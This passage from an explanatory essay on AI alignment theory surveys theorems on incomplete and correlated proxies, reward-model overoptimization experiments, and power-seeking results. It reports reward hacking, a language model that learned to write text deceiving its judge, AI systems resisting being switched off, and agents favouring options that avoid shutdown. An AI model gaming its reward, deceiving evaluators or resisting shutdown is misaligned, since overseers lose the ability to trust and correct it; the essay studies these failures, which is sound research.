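Output can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, even if the robot destroys the river completely. Most of that gain comes early, so if the floor drops from −5 to −10, the robot will use up five more units of cleanliness to raise output by only another 0.003.

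The AI researcher Stuart Russell had already made a similar point informally, observing that a system optimizing a function of many variables will often push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values. A reviewer quoted this in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) and welcomed a formal version. Theorem 1 replaces "often" with "always" and specifies which extreme, but only because the model assumes that every attribute competes with every other for resources.

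That assumption implies that the robot can always let an unmentioned attribute fall without making anything else harder to achieve. But a real factory might need clean river water for cooling. Polluting the river would then eventually reduce output, so a robot that maximized output would have a reason to protect the river. The model excludes this kind of dependence. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper said too little about how much its result depended on such assumptions, so a cursory reader could think it proved more than it did.

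### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the human ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it unsurprising and note that the final state may not even be bad. Suppose the resource constraint in the example were instead x + y ≤ 0. The robot would still lower the river to its minimum, say −10, but output would rise to 10. The human would have exchanged one good for an equal amount of another, so true utility would stay at zero.

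Theorem 2 identifies when this can't happen. For any utility level u, however low, any incomplete proxy of the kind described above, and any attribute the proxy leaves out, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to u or below if that attribute's floor is low enough. This is guaranteed if and only if, for every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact.

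A compact set includes its own edges and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe the condition as meaning that if the world changes too much in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The factory example satisfies it. Output can't exceed 0.69, so for true utility to be at least −4, cleanliness must be at least −4.69, and the same limits apply with output and cleanliness swapped. The simpler constraint x + y ≤ 0 fails the condition because more output can always make up for a dirtier river, so the states with a utility of at least −4 form an infinite strip.

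Compactness is enough because it guarantees that, among the possible states with a utility of at least −4, some state has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can lower the unmentioned attribute slightly, if the floor allows, and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy counts. The new state scores higher on the proxy than any state with a utility of at least −4, so its utility must be below −4. The robot's final state maximizes the proxy, so it scores at least as high as this new state and its utility must also be below −4. In the example, a floor of about −4.69 or lower guarantees a final utility of −4 or worse.

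The proof of the converse is by construction. If the set isn't compact, some attribute can go to infinity while utility stays above u. We can then design a proxy that makes the robot follow that path, repeatedly returning to states with utility of at least u.

The reviewer who complained about the assumptions restated Theorem 2 in plain language, saying that moving arbitrarily far must eventually do arbitrary amounts of harm unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without doing so. Another reviewer thought it was obvious that a user could lose a lot if the objective covered only some attributes. Both comments are fair, but they slightly understate the result. Inventing one bad proxy is easy, as Garrett did, but Theorem 2 covers every incomplete proxy and every path the robot could take. Under its conditions, the human therefore can't avoid the harm by choosing the attributes more cleverly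 or using a better optimization algorithm.

However, the paper's phrase "arbitrarily low overall utility" is easy to misread, because it applies only across a series of imagined worlds with lower and lower floors. In any one world the floors are fixed, so the loss is finite and may be small. The compactness condition also requires that utility would fall without limit if the floors were removed, so the theorem assumes from the start that outcomes can get arbitrarily bad.

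A different starting point shows how much the floor matters. Suppose the factory is underdeveloped, with output at −2 and cleanliness at 0.62, which gives a true utility of −1.38. The human again tells the robot to maximize output, and the robot uses all the available resources throughout. True utility first climbs to zero, its highest possible value, when both attributes are at zero, and then declines as the robot continues. If the floor is at −1, the final utility is −0.51, which is still better than at the start, but if the floor is at −5, the final utility is −4.31, which leaves the human worse off than if the robot had never been switched on.

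### Sensitivity

In the last example the proxy changed from helpful to harmful at a particular point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe such changes with a quantity they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of an attribute is the rate at which utility rises with it, divided by the rate at which it uses up resources:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. This is roughly the benefit to the human of spending one more unit of resources on that attribute. They also describe it as how much the human cares about the attribute in the current state, which is a bit misleading, since an attribute can have a low sensitivity because it is expensive to increase.

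In the underdeveloped factory, output has a sensitivity of about 7.4 and cleanliness about 0.54, so moving resources from the river to the factory is worthwhile. When both attributes are at zero, both sensitivities are 1, and moving resources either way gains nothing. When cleanliness has fallen to −5, its sensitivity is about 148 and that of output is about 0.5. The robot is still moving resources from the river to the factory, although the human would now gain nearly 300 times as much from a small increase in cleanliness as from an equal increase in output.

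Sensitivity also provides a simpler test for Theorem 2's compactness condition. By Proposition 1, the condition holds if three requirements are met. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute increases, and must eventually approach zero. U and C must each be sums of separate terms for each attribute. The resource cost of a small increase in any attribute must never drop below some fixed positive amount. These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. The factory example fails the third, because the cost of a small increase approaches zero as an attribute falls, but it still satisfies the compactness condition.

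The test shows that the theorem describes a world in which returns diminish for everything people value, so a city gains less from each new factory and suffers more from each further loss of clean water. This seems true of many things, and it explains why a proxy can be useful for a while and then become harmful even though no one has changed it.

### A recommender system

The paper's example is a system that ranks content for a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. This constraint represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. The site starts with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are high.

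Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the paper's plot, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly while the proxy keeps rising. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, so that the squares add up to 100 and true utility is 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, true utility rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. True utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

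The example does not strictly meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it does and that this is why the decline occurs. The model requires C to rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares does so only when the attributes are zero or more. Below zero, making the community's well-being worse would take more of the users' attention, so a system that maximizes revenue and engagement would stop at zero even if the floor were far lower. True utility would end at 14.1 however low the floor was, whereas under Theorem 2 the loss can be as large as one likes.

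The example fits Theorem 1 if the floors are at zero. It illustrates the rise and fall of true utility, but not unlimited loss. A constraint made of exponentials, like the one for the factory, would avoid the problem because an exponential always rises.

### Freezing attributes, switching off and updating the proxy

The theorems concern a robot that pursues one fixed proxy forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider what happens if the human restricts the robot or changes the proxy as the world changes. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that U is concave and C is convex, which makes returns diminish smoothly.

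One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any unmentioned attribute. The human gives it a proxy that equals true utility as long as those attributes keep their current values. Because they don't change, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility (Proposition 2). A reviewer said this result was more a definition than a theorem.

The guarantee can also be worth very little. In the factory example, all the resources are already in use, so a robot that may not touch the river can't increase output. It could help only if some resources were idle. The designer also has to forbid changes to a large set of attributes without being able to list them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard and expect it to remain so.

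Even a robot that could hold features outside the proxy constant might cause trouble by doing so. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what would happen if the environment contained a growing tree whose height was not in the proxy. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The remedy therefore suits only a world in which nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

The alternative is to let the human intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the human looks at everything that has happened so far and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Disaster is then no longer guaranteed, because the human can switch the robot off at the start. But immediate shutdown is also the best strategy if the human wants the best guaranteed result against the worst possible robot, and it yields zero benefit (Proposition 3). That robot could make a huge cut in an attribute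 the proxy leaves out, just to increase the proxy slightly, before the human could react.

To get a more useful result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient. It may still take resources away from unmentioned attributes, but only to spend them on attributes in the proxy, and it makes only the changes needed for its gain in the proxy. For example, an efficient recommender system can reduce diversity only if doing so increases revenue.

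If the robot is efficient, the human should put the attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy. By Theorem 3, any efficient improvement in this proxy near the current state also improves true utility. The robot can only move resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. This changes the sensitivities, but too little to cancel the gain if the robot stays close enough to the current state.

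In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start, so the designers chose the right proxy. Their mistake was to keep using it after all four attributes had reached 5.

If the human updates the proxy often enough, a series of small guaranteed improvements adds up to a large one. Proposition 4 defines "often enough" using the greatest distance the robot can move between interventions, which is its top speed multiplied by the time between them. That distance has to be short enough that the current proxy is still a good guide when the human next intervenes. Hadfield-Menell said in an Imbue interview (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*) that proxies used in this way may not define what people want in the long run but can provide "local directions of improvement".

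The process may stop short of the best possible state. Suppose the human can name only two attributes. If revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at about 7.2, true utility is about 19.2. The first three tie for the highest sensitivity, so there is no clear top two and Theorem 3 offers no guarantee.

Proposition 5 overcomes this by combining the two remedies. The human names the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot keeps everything else fixed. If the human names revenue and well-being, both end at about 5.8, and true utility rises to 19.7. Repeating the procedure brings true utility arbitrarily close to 20. The result is optimal, but the procedure requires a robot that can leave all other attributes alone and a human who keeps intervening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that each requirement is hard to meet in practice.

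One reviewer objected that the human would need to know U and C to work out the sensitivities, and that a human who knew U could simply give it to the robot. This is a little too strong, because using Theorem 3 requires knowing only which attributes are most worth increasing now and how utility depends on those few. People can often tell that they need cleaner water without being able to describe everything they value. But they do need to notice the problem, and as the reviewer pointed out, much of the difficulty is that people don't know all the attributes their utility is most sensitive to. The reviewer also saw no proof that human intervention was necessary, only that it was sufficient under strong assumptions. The published abstract calls some interaction "desirable".

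### What the model has in common with Part I

Clarke reduced Part I to five claims, and the model supports the first half of the last one, that proxies eventually diverge from what people care about. It gives conditions under which this must happen to any incomplete proxy. It also shows that a period of real improvement beforehand, which Christiano expected too, is no evidence that the proxy is safe.

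However, the early improvement has different causes in the story and the model. In Christiano's story, corporations at first make profits by serving their customers, so pursuing the proxy produces what people value. In the model, customer satisfaction only competes with profit for resources, so pursuing profit cannot produce it. True utility rises at first only if the attributes in the proxy happen to start out in short supply. The model therefore does not represent the point at which a company finds that manipulating customers is more profitable than serving them.

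The earlier claims are mostly built into the model as assumptions. The human can't specify everything, uses a proxy anyway, and from the start can change the world only through the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not model machine learning, so their results don't help decide whether training favours goals that are easy to measure. A reviewer objected in 2020 that no existing system could carry out arbitrary tasks as this robot does, and that engineers test each objective before they rely on it. Part I avoids the first half of this objection by describing many systems that together run most of society, but the model has only one robot.

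The model has only one human and one robot, so it also leaves out competition. In the model, a company that saw its proxy failing could switch the robot off and lose only further gains. In Part I, it would lose business to rivals that kept their systems running, which is what Clarke meant by short-term incentives. The model also leaves out disagreement between people about whether things are going well.

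The model also leaves out faked measurements. When the proxy includes advertising revenue, revenue actually rises, whereas the police in Christiano's story improve their figures by suppressing complaints, without improving safety. The model covers only subset proxies, which count some of what people value and omit the rest. A complaint figure is a correlated proxy, a separate quantity that usually moves with safety. Neth later criticized this restriction in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to proxies that depend on every attribute.

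The model's biggest omission is lock-in. However bad the state of the world, the human can recover by giving the robot a new proxy, so the loss in Theorem 2 lasts only because the human never does. Suppose the factory has run the river down to −10. Cleanliness now has a sensitivity of about 22,000, so a new proxy that includes it would bring rapid improvement, and the robot would follow that proxy as readily as the old one. Nothing in the model goes extinct or wears out, and no skill disappears for lack of practice.

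Proxy updating therefore works in the model because people have the powers that Part I describes them as losing. The human sees the true state of the world at every interval and knows which attributes are most neglected, and the robot always accepts a new proxy or being switched off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognize that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to adjust the proxy, but they do not model a robot that interferes. Carlier and Davidson found the same gap in the economic models, which assume that somebody will enforce the contract.

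The remedy also conflicts with the claim that some goals are hard to measure. The model limits how many attributes the human can put into the proxy, but not which ones. Suppose the website's designers notice the problem late, when revenue and engagement are at 6 and diversity and well-being have fallen to 3.7. Under Theorem 3, they should now optimize diversity and well-being. But according to the paper, diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely challenging, which is presumably why the designers left both out. If well-being can never be part of a proxy, updating the proxy can't protect it, and the best the designers can do is stop optimizing.

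The model is more useful for showing what Part I leaves unspecified, such as how far the things people value can fall. The size of the loss in Theorem 2 depends entirely on these floors, which Christiano's post does not give. Clarke's four versions of the locked-in world differ roughly in where the floors are.

The other is how quickly AI systems change the world compared with how quickly people can respond. Carlier and Davidson report an objection to Part I from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that, since the industrial revolution, people seem to have used more and more proxies and optimized them harder and harder, yet life has kept getting better. Proposition 4 suggests this is because people have usually revised their proxies before the damage outweighed the benefits. Under Theorem 2 alone, it would look like luck. Christiano worries that growth will accelerate beyond anything people can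 follow, which would mean that the condition in Proposition 4 no longer holds. The model can't show whether he is right, because the modeller chooses both the robot's speed and the time between interventions.

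## Objections to the theorem and later versions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem guarantees a large loss only if the world satisfies their compactness condition and an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. In an article forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth adopts their model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

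### Whether compactness is the right condition

Neth's example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). People value them equally, so true utility is x + y. Limited resources allow only combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. In the best possible state, both are at about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. If people maximize happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, they end up with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, so true utility is also about 4.25.

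Whether this counts as a failure depends on the attributes' starting values. If both started at 3, true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it has risen from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off than if they had done nothing. The example satisfies compactness in both cases, so compactness can't separate harmful proxies from useful ones.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can't fall below zero, the set of allowed states with a utility of at least zero includes every state that the resource constraint allows. That set is unbounded, because it is always possible to have less of something (the condition ignores the floors), so it isn't compact. Neth illustrates this by putting x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order.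 People still rank every state as before, and maximizing happiness still leads to the same corner, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

This doesn't undermine the theorem, which is about unlimited losses. But a proxy can also do serious harm when losses are limited, so unlimited loss is a poor general explanation of proxy failure.

### Two conditions based on balance

Neth suggests replacing compactness with one of two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every possible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy pushes all unmentioned attributes to their floors, so it cannot lead to the best possible state. The happiness example satisfies this condition because the best state contains a lot of beauty. But falling short of the best possible state is not much of a failure if people still end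 up better off than before.

Actual Balance therefore requires that some attribute the proxy omits starts above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. If so, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started. In the example, a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if both attributes start at 3 but fails if both start at 2.

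Actual Balance sorts the cases correctly but assumes most of the conclusion. Theorem 1 already drives the unmentioned attribute to its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any such state is worse than the present. It is easier to apply to real cases than the condition that the set of acceptable worlds is compact, which is hard to check. The residents of a town, for example, can ask whether they would be worse off than today if their river were as dirty as possible, however much their factories produced. They only have to judge which states are better than others, not assign numbers to value. Neth expects the condition to hold quite often, because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded.

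Both conditions rely on Theorem 1 and its assumption that every attribute competes with every other for resources. They describe only where optimization ends. Neth points out that calculating how long the decline takes to arrive requires further assumptions about the process.

He also defines two measures of the loss from using a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible true utility minus the true utility from maximizing the proxy, which is about 2.4 in the example. Actual proxy loss is true utility at the start minus true utility at the end, which is 1.75 if both attributes start at 3 and −0.25 if both start at 2.

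Ideal loss helps decide whether to use a proxy at all. If finding out what people truly value and maximizing that would use up 1 unit of utility, it would be worth doing to avoid a loss of 2.4. If it would use up 3, the proxy would be better, even though it leads to a world without beauty.

### Changing the proxy or stopping

Neth doubts that people could keep updating the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. Different attributes matter most in different states, so people would need to be able, in principle, to measure every attribute. If they could, it isn't clear why they would use a proxy. He agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that it would be hard to hold the other attributes constant. The proof that updating can reach the best state also assumes compactness, which he has already rejected.

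He prefers a weaker strategy that he calls "chill optimization". People pursue the best proxy they can think of while watching whether life in general is getting better or worse. If it gets worse, they stop and look for a better proxy. They may never reach the best state, and they may not even improve on the starting state, because true utility could fall from the first step. But they only need to know whether things are improving overall, not how much each attribute matters.

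Even this can be difficult to tell, because the effects of a proxy may take years to appear and a decline may have some other cause, such as a natural disaster. The strategy also fails if an AI system resists being switched off, although Neth thinks this problem is probably easier to solve than finding the best proxy for every state. In Part I, educated observers disagree about whether their situation is bad, so they lack the only information the strategy requires.

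### Subset and correlated proxies

Happiness is a subset proxy in Neth's example, but Christiano's proxies are mostly correlated ones. *What failure looks like* gives five pairs of goals:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them figure out what's true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge |
| Improving their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
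| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their control over resources |

In most of these pairs, the easy goal is a sign of the hard one and not part of it. Wealth on paper is a borderline case, since money gives its owner some control over resources.

A correlated proxy can look reliable until people start to optimize it. Suppose an hour of patrolling prevents one crime and therefore one report, while an hour spent discouraging victims from reporting crimes prevents two reports. As long as no officer discourages victims, the number of reports is a perfect guide to the number of crimes. But a police force that cares only about reducing reports will stop patrolling.

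Neth notes that Theorem 1 can cover cases like this. Its proof requires the proxy to increase with the attributes it counts, but doesn't require the same of true utility. When people value only x and the proxy is y, maximizing y pushes x to its floor if the two compete for resources, as patrolling and discouraging victims compete for officers' time. This would explain why a correlation can disappear once people optimize for the proxy. However, the model can't represent the original correlation because it contains no probabilities.

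Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add the probabilities. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, such as how people normally drive. A proxy is r-correlated if its score and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 across the situations and actions the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it can earn less true reward than the base policy does. Like Actual Balance, this definition compares the result with what people already had.

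Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to minimize everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. When the autonomous cars were trained to maximize average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp for long, so this failure could not be predicted from the correlation observed in normal traffic.

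Their definition is broader than Neth's category, because a proxy that leaves something out can also correlate with true reward. For example, the proxy in their pandemic simulation omits the political cost of lockdowns, so it is also a subset proxy.

### Bad proxies that pass a test

An obvious response is to test an AI system's values before relying on them. Cross and colleagues model researchers who train an agent, check that its value function is close enough to people's, and then let it optimize the world. They ask whether a disastrous agent could pass the check.

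They define an optimizer as a rule that takes an agent's value function, g, a starting probability for each state of the world and an amount of optimizing power, k, and gives new probabilities. If k is zero, the probabilities don't change. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls. As k goes to infinity, it approaches the highest level available, and nearly all the probability moves to states whose value is close to that level. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

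An agent's value function is η-catastrophic if expected human value ends up at η or below as k grows without limit, for every optimizer and all starting probabilities. It is catastrophic if expected human value falls to that of the worst state. The definition is strict, since a value function that leads to ruin under only some optimizers does not qualify.

In the first of their three frameworks, the world has a finite number of states, N, and every state has a value between 0 and 1. An agent passes the test if it disagrees with people about at most a fraction β of the states. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic agent can pass if and only if β is at least 1/N, meaning the test allows disagreement about at least one state.

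Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two approaching trains will crash if both turn.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, so it passes if β is 1/4. If all four outcomes start equally likely and the agent is a Boltzmann optimizer, the probability of a crash rises from 25% at k = 0 to about 70% at k = 10 and more than 99% at k = 50. Expected human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to less than 0.01.

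Each additional switch doubles the number of outcomes, so ten switches give 1,024, and the test would have to rule out a disagreement about even one of them. The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic agent must undervalue all of those and overvalue a terrible one. If there are m perfect states, and people assign at least three different values in total, a catastrophic agent can pass only if β is at least (m + 1)/N.

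The second framework has a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The researchers draw states at random, and the agent passes if the probability that its values differ from people's by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic agent can always pass, however small α and β are. To construct one, they take people's value function and add a very narrow spike at the worst state, so that it becomes the state the agent values most (the full proof needs further adjustments). A random sample will probably miss the spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimizer will find it.

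The third framework is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The agent values everything people value but may make different tradeoffs. Cross and colleagues call its value function a tradeoff proxy. They show that the damage such a proxy can do depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if people value some state on the frontier at η or less. For example, a restaurant agent that values the number of meals served and customer satisfaction could still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

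This result applies to Neth's example, where the frontier runs from a world with only happiness to a world with only beauty, and each end is worth 4.25. An agent that values both but gives happiness 20 times as much weight will choose the world without beauty, just like an agent that ignores beauty. Listing everything people value therefore doesn't protect against this if the weights are wrong enough. But no tradeoff proxy can do worse than 4.25 here, although the worst possible state is worth zero. A fully catastrophic tradeoff proxy requires an oddly shaped set of possibilities, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

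All these theorems show that a bad value function exists and could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. This makes them weaker in one respect than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2, which applies to every incomplete proxy. The agent with the spike might be one of an enormous number that pass, and there is no obvious reason why training would make an agent place a high value on the worst state in the world. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict.

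To calculate the probability of catastrophe, they would need a probability for each value function that training might produce. They consider assuming that simpler functions are more likely, since there is evidence that machine learning favours simplicity. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and choosing a different language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes.

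Other theorists have obtained a result about probability by making more assumptions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a model from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) in which an agent that optimizes over a large set of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. That probability applies within the model, and experiments are needed to find out what happens in practice.

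### Measuring proxy failure in language models

Developers often train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then optimize the language model for the reward model's score. This score is a correlated proxy for human judgement, because nobody values the score for its own sake.

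To see when such a proxy fails, researchers have to keep measuring what people prefer, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

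As optimization continued, the proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Roughly, α is the initial benefit of optimization and β is how quickly that benefit disappears. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

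Larger reward models and more data led to better gold scores. Larger language models gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall in the gold score is that optimization leads to kinds of answers that were not in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Under fairly standard assumptions, random errors in the reward model would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not make it fall.

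They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies, which omit some of what matters. The comparison is loose, because the experiment doesn't show that the qualities of an answer compete for resources as Theorem 1 requires. But the experiment does support the first half of Clarke's fifth claim, that proxies eventually diverge from their targets, for learned proxies that nobody designed to fail.

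Gao and colleagues also estimated how much updating the proxy helps. If developers collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model k times over the same total distance, the final gold score should increase by βd log k. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so each further update helps less. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same between rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

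The gold score still rises and then falls with newer models and methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on models trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

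Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges with up to 14 billion parameters to imitate it, then used them to train three language models. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, all three language models ended training with low scores from the gold judge. Making the smaller judges larger generally raised the peak gold-judge score and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent the decline.

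More data helps only slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that optimization could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the same curve continues, a further improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Choosing the proxy that does best on a test may not help either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of examples, but training with judges that answered immediately produced better language models in seven of eight matched comparisons. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Cross and colleagues' theorems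 suggest that a fixed test could mislead because it samples the answers that exist before optimization and can miss the ones that optimization will find.

A more promising approach is to keep the optimized policy close to ordinary behaviour. Developers usually do this with a penalty based on KL divergence, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent the decline. Laidlaw and colleagues use a different penalty, based on how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action compared with the base policy. They prove that

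true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy has departed from it. Each gain is in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy score has risen by 1. If χ² is 1, true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

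They tested the penalty in five settings. The table shows the true reward in each, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

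Optimizing the proxy alone was worse than the base policy in every setting, and adding the penalty made it better. These results use the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer who can't observe true reward would have to estimate. The penalty can also prevent a policy from achieving much of the possible benefit. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained directly on true reward reached −2.65. In Neth's terms, the penalty removed the actual proxy loss there but left about a third of the ideal loss.

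In all these experiments, researchers could recognise failure because they had a gold score they trusted. Liu and colleagues found a case where that trust was misplaced. When they trained language models with judges that had learned to reason like the gold judge, the gold score kept rising. They read about 100 answers from one of these models and found that it had learned to write text that deceived the gold judge instead of giving better answers. The same model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by a different AI model.

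Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might break down once models could manipulate the proxy. Here the manipulation also worked on the measure of truth, and people noticed only because the answers were simple enough to read. Christiano's story describes a society whose systems have become too complex for anyone to check this way.

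## Theorems about power-seeking and the story of Part II

Part II of Christiano's story depends on the claims that many different goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, and that training will come across and keep a system with such a goal.

The first claim, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is older than the story. In Nick Bostrom's version, some means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. Sceptics replied that this projects human ambitions onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute by working out which behaviour is best across all possible goals in a simple class of environments. Shah was a co-author, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

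### Counting outcomes

Their environments are Markov decision processes, the standard setting in reinforcement learning theory. The world has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent picks an action that determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible total. Rewards shrink by a factor γ with each step into the future, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

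Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take many reward functions, find the most that an agent starting in state s could earn under each, and average the results:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward attainable from s, and R(s) is the reward for s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

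Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk into a hall with three doors, each leading to a room where it will stay. If the reward for each of the four possible endings is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it is off, the average of a single draw. In the hall its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

To see which action is better for most goals, we can rank the four endings from best to worst, which gives 24 possible rankings. A patient robot heads for whichever ending ranks first. Being off ranks first in six of them. In each of those six, swapping "off" with any of the three rooms produces a ranking in which the robot should enter the hall. The 18 rankings produced this way are all different, so entering the hall is optimal in 18 of the 24, or three quarters.

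The theorems extend this argument to larger environments. Suppose the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, with the states relabelled. Then, under some conditions on what the agent can reach by other routes, any reward function that favours the smaller set can be turned into one that favours the larger set by swapping rewards between corresponding states. So among all the ways of shuffling a reward function's numbers between states, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller, which is what "most reward functions" means in the paper.

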